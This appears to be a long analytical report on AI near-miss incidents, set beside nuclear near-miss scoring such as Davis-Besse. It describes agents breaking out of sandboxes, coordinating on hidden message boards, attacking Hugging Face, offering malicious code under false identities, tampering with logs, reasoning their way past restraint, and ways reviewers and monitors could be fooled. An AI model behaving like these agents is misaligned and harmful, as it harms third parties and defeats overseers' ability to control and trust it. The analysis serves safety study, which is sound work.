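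The word "tried" is in quotation marks because the definition doesn't require the model to have intentions. Harding and Sharadin offer a test of behaviour instead. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24 and stay the same when we ask for "the sum of" the two numbers. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets the original question right but fails the test.

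Under this definition, a model's failure in one set of conditions is weak evidence that it lacks a capability, because it might succeed in others. A refusal doesn't show inability, because a model that declines a task hasn't tried it.

AISI's agent, which offered malicious code to a software project, seems to have tried in this sense. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so it was responding to what affected whether the code would be accepted. The attempt failed. The incident shows that the model could write the code, create false identities and keep up a campaign, but it doesn't show whether the model could get malicious code past a careful maintainer.

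One objection to the analysis concerns a model trained so well that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. We might want to say that this model can't write hate speech, although it still seems true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin admit the problem and suggest also requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would bring about the result. But the original analysis, which counts the model as capable, may be more useful to someone worried about latent capabilities, because a little further training can often undo a model's refusals and make the skill usable.

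It can also be unclear whose capability a near miss has shown. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Harding and Sharadin count the software around a model as part of the background conditions, so the agents' message board would be a condition under which each copy of the model can do more. But they also say that very complex surroundings may amount to a new model. Either way, testing agents one at a time won't reveal what they can do together.

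### Was it skill or luck?

Suppose we think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has the skill to break into a well-run company's systems. Suppose also that a model with the skill succeeds in 40% of attempts, while one without it succeeds in 2%, by finding a publicly exposed password by chance.

A single success is then 20 times as likely from a skilled model as from an unskilled one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of skill rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. After three independent successes the likelihood ratio is 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, and the probability is nearly 99%.

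However, the successes have to be independent. If all three attempts relied on the same stray password, the model needed to be lucky only once. If an unskilled model with the password would do as well in the second and third attempts as a skilled one, those attempts add no evidence, and the probability stays at 17%. An unskilled model would also succeed about 20 times in 1,000 attempts, so a report that an agent got in is weak evidence unless we know how many agents tried.

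Success by different routes is better evidence of a capability than repeated success by one route, because each route would need separate luck. Recovery from setbacks is good evidence for a similar reason, since an agent that got past the first barrier by luck would probably stop at the next. OpenAI reports that on 9 July one agent gained full control of the machine hosting its test environment, and that a second agent did so independently that night. Network controls then blocked the second agent's attempt to reach the internet, and it found a way around them.

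Other repetitions that week were less informative. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, others used the message board to reproduce it. This confirms that the method worked and that the agents could follow it, but it doesn't show that each could have discovered it.

An agent may also appear to succeed at a task without using the capability the task is meant to test. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their hacking tasks without doing the hacking. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check in place, so the answers would have passed. The usual remedy is log analysis, which means reading what agents did as well as their scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for this, and its examples include agents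 that altered test code to report a success.

A model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if it makes enough attempts. One that breaks in once in 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get in at least once in 10,000 independent attempts, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) would class its successes as lucky guesses rather than stable capability. Harding and Sharadin let the required level of reliability depend on the capability. For a break-in, it should be very low, because one success is enough and failures may have almost no consequences for the attacker.

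### How much standard tests miss

A failed test is evidence against a capability only to the extent that a capable model would have passed. A common reason capable models fail is that they run out of tokens, the fragments of words they read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That model would fail ten independent attempts in a row only 3% of the time with the larger allowance, but 60% of the time with the smaller one, so ten failures with the smaller allowance are hardly evidence against the capability.

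Small token allowances used to be sensible because older models mostly got stuck long before they ran out. But AISI and Irregular found that models released from about November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual allowance. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the allowance rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the strongest models, given 2.5 million tokens, had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. Given 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the larger allowance, so a laboratory that tested only with the smaller one would have underestimated both what its current models could do and how fast new ones were improving.

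The effect of allowing more inference compute varies by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. Larger allowances helped considerably in hacking and advanced mathematics, but on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual range. In one version of most of the tests, the models could submit up to 999 answers and were told after each one whether it was right. An agent attacking a computer often gets similar feedback, because it finds out at once whether it has got in, but an agent trying to fool a maintainer may not get a second chance.

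Standard tests can also err in the other direction. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that test tasks tend to resemble the tasks developers train their models on, which can make the models look better than they are. But it also observes that finding out the most a model can do requires its best performance, with enough resources to get past incidental failures, rather than an average over hundreds of low-cost runs.

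If a model never passes a task, the task may be broken. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking for this before concluding that the model is incapable. Broken tasks may explain at least some of the 22% of ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models never solved. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. If that is right, the models must have solved some of these tasks in an unintended way.

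A model's failure is much better evidence that it lacks a capability when testers have done everything they could to make it succeed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "high" risk level in both fields. Someone might still do better with gpt-oss, but this was a far more serious attempt to find its limits than ten short runs with an ordinary prompt.

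### Four steps out of five

A near miss usually leaves a plan unfinished. Suppose the plan has five steps and a model has completed four. Its success on those four is evidence about the fifth only if the fifth requires the same skill.

Suppose a strong model passes each step 90% of the time, a weak one passes 50% of the time, and we think a model is equally likely to be either. Before the attempt, we would give the model a 70% chance of passing any given step. Four passes make it about 91% likely that the model is strong, which raises its chance of passing the fifth step to about 87%. But if the fifth step requires a different capability, and strong and weak models both pass it 5% of the time, the model's chance is still 5% after the four passes.

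AISI's agent was closer to the second case. It failed to convince a wary person, which is a different task from writing code or creating false identities. The step nearest the harm is often the hard one, because defenders put their effort there. But when the missing step is routine, as when a package only needs a more popular name to spread further, an agent that completes four steps out of five is most of the way to causing the harm.

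Counting steps can mislead even when all of them count towards one score. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the simulated company network, or about two thirds. That average is a poor summary, because the model took over the network in three of its ten attempts, completing all 32 steps, and must have averaged about 18 in the other seven.

Evaluators sometimes test each step separately, starting the agent from a prepared position. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what such tests establish if the agent fails every time. In their example, it fails ten times at each of four steps. We can then be confident that its chance of completing all four steps in real use is at most 1%, as long as it gets a limited number of tries, each at a single step. That limit is at least 169 tries if every failure sends the agent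 back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the progress it has made.

Suppose a task has four steps, and an agent passes each step 10% of the time and can make 20 attempts at steps in total. If it has to start again after each failure, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is below 0.2%. If it keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and the chance is about 13%.

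The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly in the second position. They posted passwords and methods on their message board, so when one agent's run ended, others could continue from where it stopped, whereas a lone agent in a test starts from nothing. Even the figure of 10 would have been too generous for agents like these, because Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the chance of passing a step never rises above the chance in the tests. Agents that teach one another what works could easily break that assumption.

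### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

The day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that it was no surprise the models could carry it out. Several independent tests had already shown that the strongest models could find unknown flaws in real software and use them to break into realistic systems. AISI had found that both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network. Epoch AI treated the models' choice to attack as a separate and very important matter.

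This was a fair judgement about hacking, but it came five weeks before METR described how the agents had organised themselves. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that agent. Other agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but teach the group something. A test that scores each agent alone can't measure this kind of organisation.

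Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR, had expected something much smaller. Cotra assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had started several helpers, and suspected that reports of agents leaving each other notes were a misunderstanding. Cotra also thought the agents were trying to get the answers to their tasks, and had never seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up their misbehaviour. When a professional model evaluator is wrong about this much, earlier testing has probably missed something. However, some of the surprise may be due to how little OpenAI had said in its first announcement.

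OpenAI's staff had seen some evidence of the agents' ability to cooperate weeks before the attack. The company had trained the main model to work with other agents through a tool provided for that purpose, and in a few cases during training, agents had also learned to communicate without the tool. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and staff came across one again in June. Even in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the board or grasp its significance. OpenAI searched its records only after the attack to find out how the habit had developed in training.

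The group may also have been less capable than it appeared. METR could not test its view that the agents achieved more together than any one of them could have alone, because it had no access to the main model. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and warns that this may have made the agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. Researchers could test the benefit of communication more directly by giving two groups of the same size the same tasks and allowances, and letting only one group communicate.

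### What a model can do and what it will do

The attack took place under unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking, some agents had allowances large enough to run for many days, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from the ability to use it in a particular setting. If a filter stopped every harmful output, the model would keep the general ability, but people could not use it to cause harm through the product. The attack is evidence of a general ability, and how much of that ability would be usable in a product depends partly on the product's safeguards.

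Cost is a weaker barrier than it may seem. In AISI's hacking tests, a run with an allowance of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even an allowance this large may be affordable for a criminal, and will become more so as prices fall.

The attack was a more realistic test than the simulations in one respect. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and in April AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Hugging Face's staff were defending its live systems, and OpenAI's agents still got in.

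None of this gives a rate for ordinary use. To forecast what an AI assistant will do in an office, we would need to know how often it meets a hopeless task, how long it may keep trying, and how often it would then look for a way around the rules. A break-in by agents that were working on hacking exercises, with their filters off, doesn't supply any of those numbers.

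## What does a near miss show about the safeguards that failed and the one that held?

In March 2002, maintenance workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, found a hole the size of an American football in the steel lid of the reactor. Acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant at full operating pressure. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the lining was not designed to do that, and the workers found the hole by chance while repairing cracks.

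After a near miss, an investigator wants to know what prevented the harm and whether it was designed to do so. At Davis-Besse, the reactor's lining prevented the harm, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. The lining was evidently stronger than its designers needed it to be, but that did not justify running the reactor for another year.

### Will it be there next time?

The chance that whatever stopped one attempt will also stop the next is:

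chance that it is there × chance that it works if it is there.

A safeguard that worked as designed does well on the first factor. The automatic defences that removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package from PyPI should be there next time too, and the registry's staff can count how often they work. But one success proves little about the second factor, because it barely changes our opinion of a safeguard we already trusted (as in the two-safeguard calculation). A safeguard can also hold and then fail. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that then found another way onto the internet, so an investigator who looked only at the first refusal would have recorded a success.

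An obstacle that nobody planned may be missing next time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents sent so much traffic through a shared service in early July that it crashed. The crash exposed the agents' takeover of the service, and rebuilding it happened to wipe their message board. Agents that sent less traffic might have kept the service and the board. During the later attack on Hugging Face, agents also got in each other's way. One complained that other agents' jobs were blocking its own and that they had ignored its requests to pause. Better organised agents would interfere with each other less, so this obstacle should shrink as models improve. An investigator estimating the danger of the next attempt should leave out unplanned obstacles unless there is reason to expect them again.

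In AISI's case, people stopped the harm. The maintainer who refused the malicious code shouldn't count as a designed safeguard. Checking code is part of a maintainer's job, but AISI had no say in how carefully anyone did it. A careful reader who spots nine malicious changes in ten, but has time to read only a quarter of what comes in, would stop 22.5% of attacks. Agents can also send code to many projects at once, while the number of careful readers stays the same.

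AISI's own alarm came later. It ended the runs and so prevented further attacks, but the maintainer had already kept the code out of the project. The safeguard that ends an incident may not be the one that prevented the worst harm, and crediting the alarm with both would make AISI's defences look better than they were.

A model can also stop an attack by refusing to continue, as Anthropic's research model did when it broke off its intrusion into a real company. Some of OpenAI's agents found the message board, judged that the others were doing wrong, and left. Some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But one agent's refusal doesn't stop the others. If 1,200 agents find the board and 99 in 100 refuse, about 12 will carry on.

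Restraint can also give way under pressure. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it judged that doing so was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent proceeded. Developers train models to show restraint, so it may be stronger or weaker in the next model, and a refusal by this year's model is only indirect evidence of how next year's will behave. The reasons a model writes down for stopping may also not be its real ones.

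### One reactor lid, two scores

The nuclear industry has two established ways to score an event in which nothing terrible happened, one similar to the modal account and the other explicitly probabilistic.

The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7, with accidents at level 4 and above. It exists mainly to tell the public how serious an event was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, rated the Davis-Besse lid a 3, according to its *Summary of Meeting with the NEI on the International Nuclear Event Scale* (2002). The scale's short description of level 3 is "near accident", with "no safety layers remaining".

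For an event without consequences, the International Atomic Energy Agency's manual (IAEA, 2001) told raters to consider which safety provisions the event had challenged and what else would have had to fail, rather than use probability techniques directly. Suppose that all of a plant's emergency generators were out of order for a month, but the outside power supply never failed. The event rates a 3 if a loss of outside power is expected at least once in the plant's working life, and a 1 if the plant's designers consider such a loss unlikely.

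So INES ratings depend on likelihood as well as modal closeness. Raters consider how many further failures an accident would have needed and how often such failures happen. They use the number of missing steps as a quick guide to likelihood.

The NRC's other method is to calculate the probability of core damage, which it does through a programme set up to study accident precursors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If an event such as a loss of outside power has occurred, analysts calculate the conditional probability that damage to the reactor core would have followed. If a safeguard was faulty but was not needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event that scores at least 1 in a million is a precursor, and one that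 scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a significant precursor.

Davis-Besse needed the second calculation because the lid never burst. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000 over one year. This figure covers three faults that existed together, though people sometimes attribute it to the lid alone. In September 2002, the plant's owner found that debris could have clogged the sump, a pit from which pumps draw water to keep cooling the reactor after a leak. In October, it found that debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

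| Fault at Davis-Besse | Added probability of core damage over a year |
| --- | --- |
| Corroded lid alone | More than 1 in 10,000 |
| Clogged sump alone | A few in a million, on the best estimates |
| Vulnerable pumps alone | A few in a million |
| All three together | 6 in 1,000 |

The combined figure is so high because the faults made each other worse. The corrosion raised the chance of a large break from about 5 in a million a year to 3 in 100. The NRC estimated that after such a break, the sump had a 20% chance of clogging, and that if it clogged, the operators had an 80% chance of failing to recover. Multiplying the three gives 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.48%, which is most of the total. Risk models had traditionally used 5 in 100,000 as the sump's chance of failure. With that figure, the same route to core damage would have had only about a 1.5 in a million chance.

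When the NRC reported the INES rating in August 2002, nobody had yet found the problems with the sump and the pumps. Finding them could not have raised the rating, because it was already 3, the maximum for a power-reactor event without actual consequences. An investigator who had only the rating would not have known how much worse the situation was than it had seemed that summer.

The INES rating, however, was ready within six months of the discovery, while the NRC finished the precursor analysis almost three years after the discovery. The estimate of 6 in 1,000 is also less certain than it looks. The NRC could not calculate a proper uncertainty range, so it varied its assumptions instead. Different assumptions about the sump moved the result from a few in 1,000 to several in 100.

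To estimate the chance that the lining would have burst, the NRC's analysts had to set aside the fact that it had held. They asked experts how large the hole might have been a year earlier and how fast it could have grown, generated many possible histories of the corrosion, and worked out in which of them the lining would have burst. A modal theorist could begin the same way, holding the leak fixed and varying the growth of the hole, but would then consider only the burst most similar to what actually happened. The NRC's analysts instead counted how often bursts occurred across all the histories.

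Neither score fully explains the event's reputation. In *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, called the event the most serious safety issue for the country's nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. Yet on the NRC's list of significant precursors, a 1991 fault at the Shearon Harris plant has the same score, and a 1985 loss of cooling water supply at Davis-Besse itself has a higher one, 1 in 100.

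The lid may have deserved its reputation because of what it showed about the people in charge. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years, and the NRC had let the plant postpone shutting down for an inspection. Missing corrosion for that long is a reason to doubt inspections everywhere in the plant, even of parts that were in good order. The precursor score measures the danger from the faults that investigators found, but not how many similar faults they should now expect to find.

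### Separate safeguards that share a part

Davis-Besse had two independent sets of emergency cooling equipment, as well as sprays to cool the containment building around the reactor. During a long emergency, all of them would have drawn water from the same sump. If debris had clogged the sump, they could all have failed together, a common-cause failure that testing the pumps with clean water would not have revealed.

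Under the IAEA's manual, two complete cooling systems count as two safety layers unless both depend on a single support, such as one power supply. In that case, there may be only one effective layer. Raters can also raise an event's score by one level if the event reveals a common-cause failure or a poor safety culture.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its test environment off the internet and apart from one another, but both protections depended on one shared service, from which the agents could fetch approved software. The agents used that service to exchange messages, and flaws in it let them reach the internet. Each of the roughly 1,200 agents that METR found on the message board had its own sandbox, an isolated environment where its code ran, but it would have been a serious mistake to count those sandboxes as 1,200 separate barriers, because the agents shared that service.

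An investigator who learns of the shared service should therefore treat the contact between agents and the internet access as largely one piece of bad news rather than two independent ones. But it is a worse piece, because it casts doubt on every other protection that relied on the service. One practical benefit is that removing the service closed a route through both protections.

Even nuclear engineers, who have studied common causes for decades, have trouble modeling them. *Identification of common cause initiating events using the NEA IRS database*, a report for Sweden's nuclear regulator, found most plants' risk models relatively weak on events that start an emergency and disable safeguards at the same time. One example is a fire that cuts the main power and also burns the cables to the backup pumps.

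For AI this combination may be normal. A fire burns the cables only if they happen to be in the way, but an agent trying to finish a task may attack whatever is stopping it. In OpenAI's case, agents sometimes tried to erase or alter the records of what they had done. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the records that its graders and monitors read. That is good evidence that OpenAI kept those records out of the agents' reach, although investigators would be least likely to notice an attempt that succeeded.

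### When an alarm doesn't count as a safeguard

The IAEA's manual also states that surveillance counts as a safety layer only if there is a way to act on what it detects. By that rule, OpenAI's alert of 27 June was not a safety layer, because the staff on call let the run continue.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the 27 June warning was one of several that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. It would be wrong to conclude from 27 June that OpenAI needed better alarms, although that may be the right conclusion from the days of the attack, when OpenAI noticed nothing.

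OpenAI now sends its most severe alerts to staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. That would make an alarm a safety layer in the IAEA's sense, provided that it sounds early enough. The attack on Hugging Face took days, but faster agents could complete an attack within the half hour that staff have to check an alert.

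### How bad could it have been?

Counting the remaining safeguards doesn't show how much harm they were preventing. INES accounts for this by capping a near miss's rating according to the worst possible accident at the facility. If that accident could not rate above level 4, a near miss there can't rate above level 2.

European aviation authorities classify an incident's risk by combining the barriers that remained with the worst credible outcome. A near collision between two aircraft scores higher if one was an airliner full of passengers than if both carried only their pilots, even if the aircraft came equally close and the same barriers remained.

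This could change the modal ranking of the AI cases, which put OpenAI's near miss below AISI's but did not account for how many people download files from Hugging Face.

Any scheme that scores near misses by the barriers left and the harm at stake has to decide how many barriers make up for how much harm, which implicitly estimates probability. Suppose an incident with one barrier left before a single death gets the same score as one with three barriers left before 100 deaths. If equal scores are supposed to mean equal expected harm, the two extra barriers must make the accident 100 times less likely, or about ten times for each barrier. That might be fair if the two barriers work independently, but it would be badly wrong if one fault could disable both, as when they share a sump.

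The score also depends heavily on which outcomes people consider credible. Aviation authorities know from a long record of crashes what happens when two airliners collide. For AI, some people would list a takeover by AI systems as a credible outcome of the Hugging Face attack, while others would list only stolen data. They could agree about every barrier and still give the event very different scores.

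### What do OpenAI's figures measure?

Because the safeguards on OpenAI's products weren't running in July, the incident can't confirm that they would have made the attack far less likely. OpenAI therefore carried out new experiments, which produced four main results:

- With the standing instructions and surrounding software of ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking exercise could fall more than a hundredfold.
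- In preliminary experiments with the settings of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the tendency could fall below 1% of its earlier level.
- A second model that reviews actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested.
- The monitors that OpenAI now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

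OpenAI also says that its filters would have flagged the high-risk answers in the exercise as unsafe. Together these results are good evidence that the July attack would have gone very differently inside a product. They also make it harder to excuse OpenAI for not running monitors on these tests, when it already used such monitors on much of its other internal work.

Even if production settings cut the share of agents that attack a hundredfold, the remaining risk would depend on the number of agents. About 700 of at least 20,000 agents took part in the attack, or at most 3.5%. A hundredfold cut would still leave about 7 attackers in every 20,000 agents. If agents act independently, the chance that at least one of 20,000 would attack is above 99.9%.

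Seven agents would probably do much less than a hundredth of the damage, since METR doubts that any agent could have got as far alone. But one agent's messages might draw in others, as happened in July. OpenAI's figure measures the tendency to attack, so it doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

Standing instructions also achieve this reduction by changing what the model tends to do, not what it can do. They reinforce the model's restraint but work only if the model follows them, so they wouldn't stop an attack if that restraint failed. This makes them valuable against an agent that drifts into an attack while trying to finish a task. They should be less useful when someone has deliberately set the agent to attack, a case that OpenAI leaves mainly to its filters.

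### If the safeguards fail together

A reviewing model could be very effective at stopping attacks even if it misses some dangerous actions. Suppose an attack takes ten dangerous actions and the model misses each one 20% of the time, independently. The chance that it misses all ten is about 1 in 10 million. One flag is enough to stop the attack if it blocks the action and someone then ends the run.

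However, the misses may not be independent. Suppose that in 1 attack in 20 the agent gives a general justification for its actions, and the reviewer accepts it every time. The reviewer then misses all ten actions in 5% of attacks, about 500,000 times as often as the first calculation suggests. OpenAI's result is compatible with either figure, because a reviewer could flag most of the actions in every tested run and still always accept a justification that didn't come up in those runs.

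It's also risky to multiply OpenAI's results together, because OpenAI tested the reviewer on runs from the July incident, in which the production settings were off. If production settings stop 99 attacks in 100, and the reviewer stops nine in ten of the rest as it did in the test, only 1 attack in 1,000 would get through. But the attacks that occur despite clear instructions to stay within bounds may be the ones for which the model's excuse is most convincing, and the same excuse might get past a second model. In the worst case, the reviewer would stop none of them, and 1 attack in 100 would still get through.

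To find out, OpenAI would have to run tests with all the safeguards on, collect the attacks that got past the instructions, and count how many the reviewer also missed. That would take many runs, because such attacks should be rare. But it would reveal much more than testing each safeguard separately, for the same reason that the NRC learned more from considering the lid and the sump together.

During its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned from the July attack to make its monitors better at catching this sort of behaviour. If the monitors it now uses include those improvements, their result on that attack is not a fair test of how well they would catch one that nobody has studied.

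### If the next model is better

All of OpenAI's results come from the models of July 2026 or from records of what those models did. A safeguard that would have stopped that attack might not stop one by a more capable model, and several safeguards could weaken at the same time. The July agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. Monitors that read this reasoning depend on that openness, and so do the investigators who check the monitors. If a later model wrote down less of what it was doing, both would miss more, and the investigators might not notice that the monitors had got worse.

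This would be a common-cause failure, with the model's ability as the cause. AI developers are making models more capable while also improving the safeguards that have to stop them, whereas at Davis-Besse, improving the pumps did not make debris more likely to clog the sump.

OpenAI accepts much of this. It concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. It has put high-risk work behind two layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. These should hold even if an agent persuades a reviewing model to approve something, because they don't depend on that model's decision. Both layers could still share a flaw in their underlying software or a configuration mistake.

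OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack its defences continuously. A testing model that resembles the agent is likely to find the holes that the agent would find, although the same resemblance may lead a reviewing model to accept the agent's excuses. The tester is less likely to find holes that only a more capable model could find, so a barrier that has survived months of these attacks may still fail the first time such a model tries it.

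## Can rerunning an AI near miss show how close it came?

An AI model is much easier to return to an earlier state than a corroded reactor or a pilot. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training produced, and on the text in front of it, which includes its instructions, its notes and the results of its actions so far. If investigators have kept both, they can restart the model from any point in the record, and it will have no memory of what it did next. The NRC's analysts couldn't reproduce the corrosion at Davis-Besse, so they had to generate hypothetical histories of it to estimate how close the lining had come to bursting. Investigators of a near collision can't rerun it with the same pilots, because the pilots remember what happened.

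The model chooses its words partly at random, so a replay, a simulated rerun of an incident, can turn out differently each time. Investigators can estimate the probability of an attack by replaying the unchanged record many times and counting how often the attack happens. They can also test modal closeness by changing a detail and seeing whether the attack still happens.

However, investigators can restore only the model's side of the incident. They can't reset the maintainer who refused the malicious code from AISI's agent. In a replay, another AI model simulates responses from the internet. A replay can show how easily the agent might have left the maintainer alone, but not how easily the maintainer might have accepted the code.

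### Sixteen edits to the notes

During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas" belonging to the exercise. If it attacked them because it sincerely believed this, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. AISI used replays to test this.

A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces the text with a summary, which serves as the model's notes. Järviniemi and colleagues took the notes from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then made up to 16 further edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns. AISI ran this test 25 times with no further edits,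 25 times with two, and so on up to 16.

The edits made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked. Even with all 16 edits, it continued in all 25 replays, although AISI counted preparing a further attack as continuing. Twenty-five replays can't show that the model always attacks, but a model that attacked only 88% of the time would attack in all 25 in only about one of every 24 such sets.

AISI then added a section to the model's notes with an explicit order not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. A developer would normally put such an order in the model's instructions, and the model might be more likely to follow it there than in its own notes.

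AISI also gave Mythos 5 the same notes and asked it about the maintainer. With about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. The model could evidently infer this from the notes, which rules out the simplest honest-mistake explanation, that it was unable to tell.

A more charitable explanation is that the model worked it out only when somebody asked. Drivers who know a street is one-way can still turn into it without thinking. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since only 11% to 57% of the replays with attacks, depending on the model, contained any written reasoning about harm to real people.

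For Mythos 5, though, there are signs of something worse than inattention. When AISI questioned it after every turn of an attack, its answers described the maintainer as simulated more and more often, though the evidence it had seen didn't justify the change. A second model reviewed the evidence from those 25 replays. It rated the evidence as counting against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, and found evidence for a link in only one.

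Mythos 5's arguments were also one-sided. All 15 types of plainly invalid justification that AISI listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file that the project kept for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have one. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign that the surroundings were fake. A model that was merely bad at judging such evidence would sometimes make mistakes in the other direction. Less capable Anthropic models also gave fewer invalid justifications, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

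Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They had no access to the training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Overall, the ten models AISI tested continued the attack in 42% of these replays. In the main comparison of seven models, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked when given notes that led them to say, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models.

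Even in the replays that AISI counted as stopped, the models typically did not undo what the agent had already done to the maintainer, so anything harmful it had posted would have stayed up.

### Early in the attack and late in it

Anthropic ran its own replays of the same run. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the record. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention a risk to real people. In replays starting mid-attack or later, the model stopped by itself only 2% of the time, or 5% if the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the attack had a kind of "momentum".

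AISI made 16 edits without any effect, but it restarted the model at the point where it was about to submit the code, and Anthropic's edits hardly worked at that stage either. The two investigations' results therefore mostly agree about the later part of the attack. It is less clear why Anthropic's early edit produced the fall from 83% to 13%. That edit came sooner than AISI's, but it also changed the model's own reasoning, while AISI's edits changed the model's notes. Trying both kinds of edit at both points would show which difference mattered.

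If timing matters most, safeguards have to act early. In 100 runs like these, a reminder at the start would prevent about 70 attacks, while a later one would prevent about three. The original run supports this, since Mythos 5 was still pressing the maintainers when it ran out of tokens and would probably have kept going if it had more.

Momentum may not affect every model or every kind of harm. AISI had earlier tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. AISI urged caution about those results, but they suggest that a model won't necessarily finish an attack just because its record contains the first half of one.

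Anthropic also judged the incident about as severe as the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It thought the model's dishonesty was worse in AISI's test, but that the model had overstepped its task somewhat less, because it had tried permitted methods first and a mistake in the set-up had made it very difficult or impossible to succeed with them. The near miss revealed a kind of deception aimed at real people that Anthropic said it had not seen in any earlier incident or internal test.

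### Equal rates, different dangers

A replay shows what models do in one situation, so AISI also wrote 100 new scenarios to test whether the behaviour was more general. Each put a model in a simulated hacking exercise with a permitted target and gave it notes on attempts that had already failed. AISI then recorded how far the model went towards attacking a person or project outside the exercise. The final stage was trying to deliver malicious code to them.

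AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated exercises before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that it attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. The October study compared eight models:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given in runs where it stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
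| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
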